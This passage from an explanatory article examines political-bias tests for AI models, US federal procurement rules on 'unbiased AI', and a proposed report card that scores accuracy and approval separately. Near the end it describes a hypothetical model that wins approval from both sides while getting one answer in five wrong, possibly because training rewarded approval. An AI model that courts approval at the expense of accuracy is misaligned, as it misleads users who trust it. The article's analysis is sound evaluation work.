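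Meta also has a neutrality evaluation. Stray and colleagues criticize all three companies' tests because they are proprietary and opaque, cover only the American left-right divide, and lack human evaluations. The charge of secrecy is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. It seems fairer for Meta, whose models did poorly in both outside comparisons. Llama came last on Anthropic's test and had the second-widest approval gap among the default answers in Stray's study.

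A model could do well on any of these tests while giving false answers.

| Test | Judges | How false answers could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | People on each side of an issue | Both sides like the answer and don't notice the error |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Members of both parties | The error doesn't sound partisan |
| Anthropic | AI model | The model defends opposite claims equally well, though one is false |
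| OpenAI | AI model | The error isn't one of the five kinds of bias |

Good answers to Anthropic's prompts may require the model to argue for something doubtful, because some users want the best case for a position. This is legitimate help with an essay, but a developer can't learn from it what the model will say when someone asks whether the position is true. OpenAI's standard for one-sided coverage is more relevant to that question. However, someone applying it has to decide whether several legitimate views exist, and when a claim is contested, people often disagree about exactly that.

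### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

These measurements now affect who can sell AI to the US government. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." In December, Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to carry it out. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the order's two principles for language models that agencies buy:

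- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas." Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

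*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order names DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of such a dogma. Vought's version leaves out the example.

Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, materials for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also request the model's standing instructions, the methods and results of its bias tests, and its scores for honesty and accuracy. Vought mentions pairs of political prompts, which Anthropic's test uses, as one possible method for testing bias. Agencies should write contracts that they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after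 two years unless the office extends it.

The memo sets no minimum score for models and requires no test with members of the public. A vendor could comply with paperwork that gives little evidence of whether the model is accurate or whether either party trusts it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, and its June draft removed that qualifier, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. BSA, a software trade group, objected that the implementation was infeasible. A coalition of contractors said they can't generally "guarantee model neutrality" because many of them resell or run models that other companies built (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,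 comments show*).

The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to the unbiased AI principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model materially more biased or degrades its truthfulness. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

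The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. In an October 20 memo, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase, Harper reported.

### The case for the rules and the worry about them

A government that uses AI to answer citizens' questions has good reason to demand accuracy. Few people on either side would object to the truth-seeking principle as written. Disclosure could also help the public, because a vendor that has to produce bias tests for an agency has already done the work needed to publish them. Andy Hall, a Stanford professor of political economy and one of the researchers behind the perceived-slant study, calls the guidance "a reasonable start" in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*.

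Hall nevertheless thinks the government shouldn't judge particular answers, because that would lead to the state control of information that the First Amendment is meant to prevent. He wants evaluators who are independent of both the government and the AI companies. He advises Forum AI, which sells such evaluations, but the concern about state control doesn't depend on his role there. He adds in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the federal effort gives no guidance on how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship.

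The order's example of a dogma is DEI, but whether DEI programs are a dogma or a fair policy is a political question that divides Americans, and it was one of the 20 issues in Stray's study. A president of the other party could keep the same contract language and name a different dogma. The government's power to suspend a model at any time, on grounds it chooses, would then give companies a reason to adjust their answers to suit whoever holds office. Hall recounts that in early 2026 the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision partly by saying that the military's AI "will not be woke."

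The disclosure requirements are easier to defend than the power to suspend. They would be more useful if agencies required accuracy results on questions that reviewers from both parties had approved. Neither the vendor nor the administration would then control which answers counted as correct.

### A two-part report card

A developer can report accuracy and approval separately, because a combined score would let high approval make up for errors.

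The accuracy part uses gold questions that the developer kept out of training. Suppose there are 400, half with answers the left would welcome and half with answers the right would welcome. In each half, 100 claims should be true and 100 false, so that a model can't do well by confirming or denying everything. Before anyone runs the model, reviewers from both parties should agree on the answers and on which side each one favors. The developer should also count evasive answers separately from wrong ones, because a model might give evasive answers mainly when the facts are unfavorable to one party.

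With 200 questions in each half and accuracy near 90%, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points. A difference of two or three points is therefore no evidence of bias. Detecting a difference that small requires several thousand questions.

For the approval part, people from both sides rate the model's answers to contested factual questions and to questions about values, with separate results for each kind of question. They should rate both fairness and approval. Some raters should see the model's name, since real users do. The developer should group raters by party and by their position on the issue.

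The figures below are invented. The developer decided in advance that "high" means at least 90% accuracy in both halves and an approval score of at least 0.65 from both sides. A stricter approval standard would be unrealistic for now because average scores in Stray's study rarely exceeded 0.70 on either side.

| Model | Accuracy when the fact favors the left | Accuracy when the fact favors the right | Approval, left | Approval, right | Accuracy / approval |
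|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 93% | 0.68 | 0.67 | High / high |
| B | 94% | 93% | 0.70 | 0.52 | High / low |
| C | 81% | 79% | 0.69 | 0.68 | Low / high |
| D | 91% | 72% | 0.70 | 0.52 | Low / low |

Judging only by these two measures, Model A is ready for release. But the evidence on gold questions is clearer than on most contested claims, so the developer should still have people from both sides read the model's answers where the evidence is harder to judge.

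Model B's answers are accurate, but raters on the right don't accept them. The developer should read those raters' objections. If they complain about a lecturing tone or sources from one side, the developer can change those without changing any facts. If they object to the facts themselves, the developer should leave the answers alone and accept the lower score.

Model C is the most dangerous of the four because neither side is likely to complain. It gets about one answer in five wrong, and people trust it anyway. The developer should not release it for political questions until its accuracy improves, and should check whether training rewarded approval too heavily.

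Model D has the same approval scores as model B, but the right has a legitimate grievance about D. The model is wrong on 28% of the questions whose answers favor the right and only 9% of the others. An executive who saw only a user survey could not tell B from D, and might dismiss both sets of complaints as partisan or weaken correct answers to satisfy both. The developer of D should correct the errors before working on tone, because making the model more agreeable first would turn it into another model C.

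The developer should publish all four numbers for each model, with sample sizes, margins of error and the share of evasive answers. It should also report the exact model version, its standing instructions and whether web search was on, because each can change the results. All answers and ratings should be public, with raters' identities removed. The gold questions are harder to release, since a model could learn any that appear online. The developer could publish half of them after each test, write replacements, and let auditors from both parties inspect the rest.

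The developer should publish the thresholds before the test, repeat the test after every major update, and publish the results even when they are worse than before.
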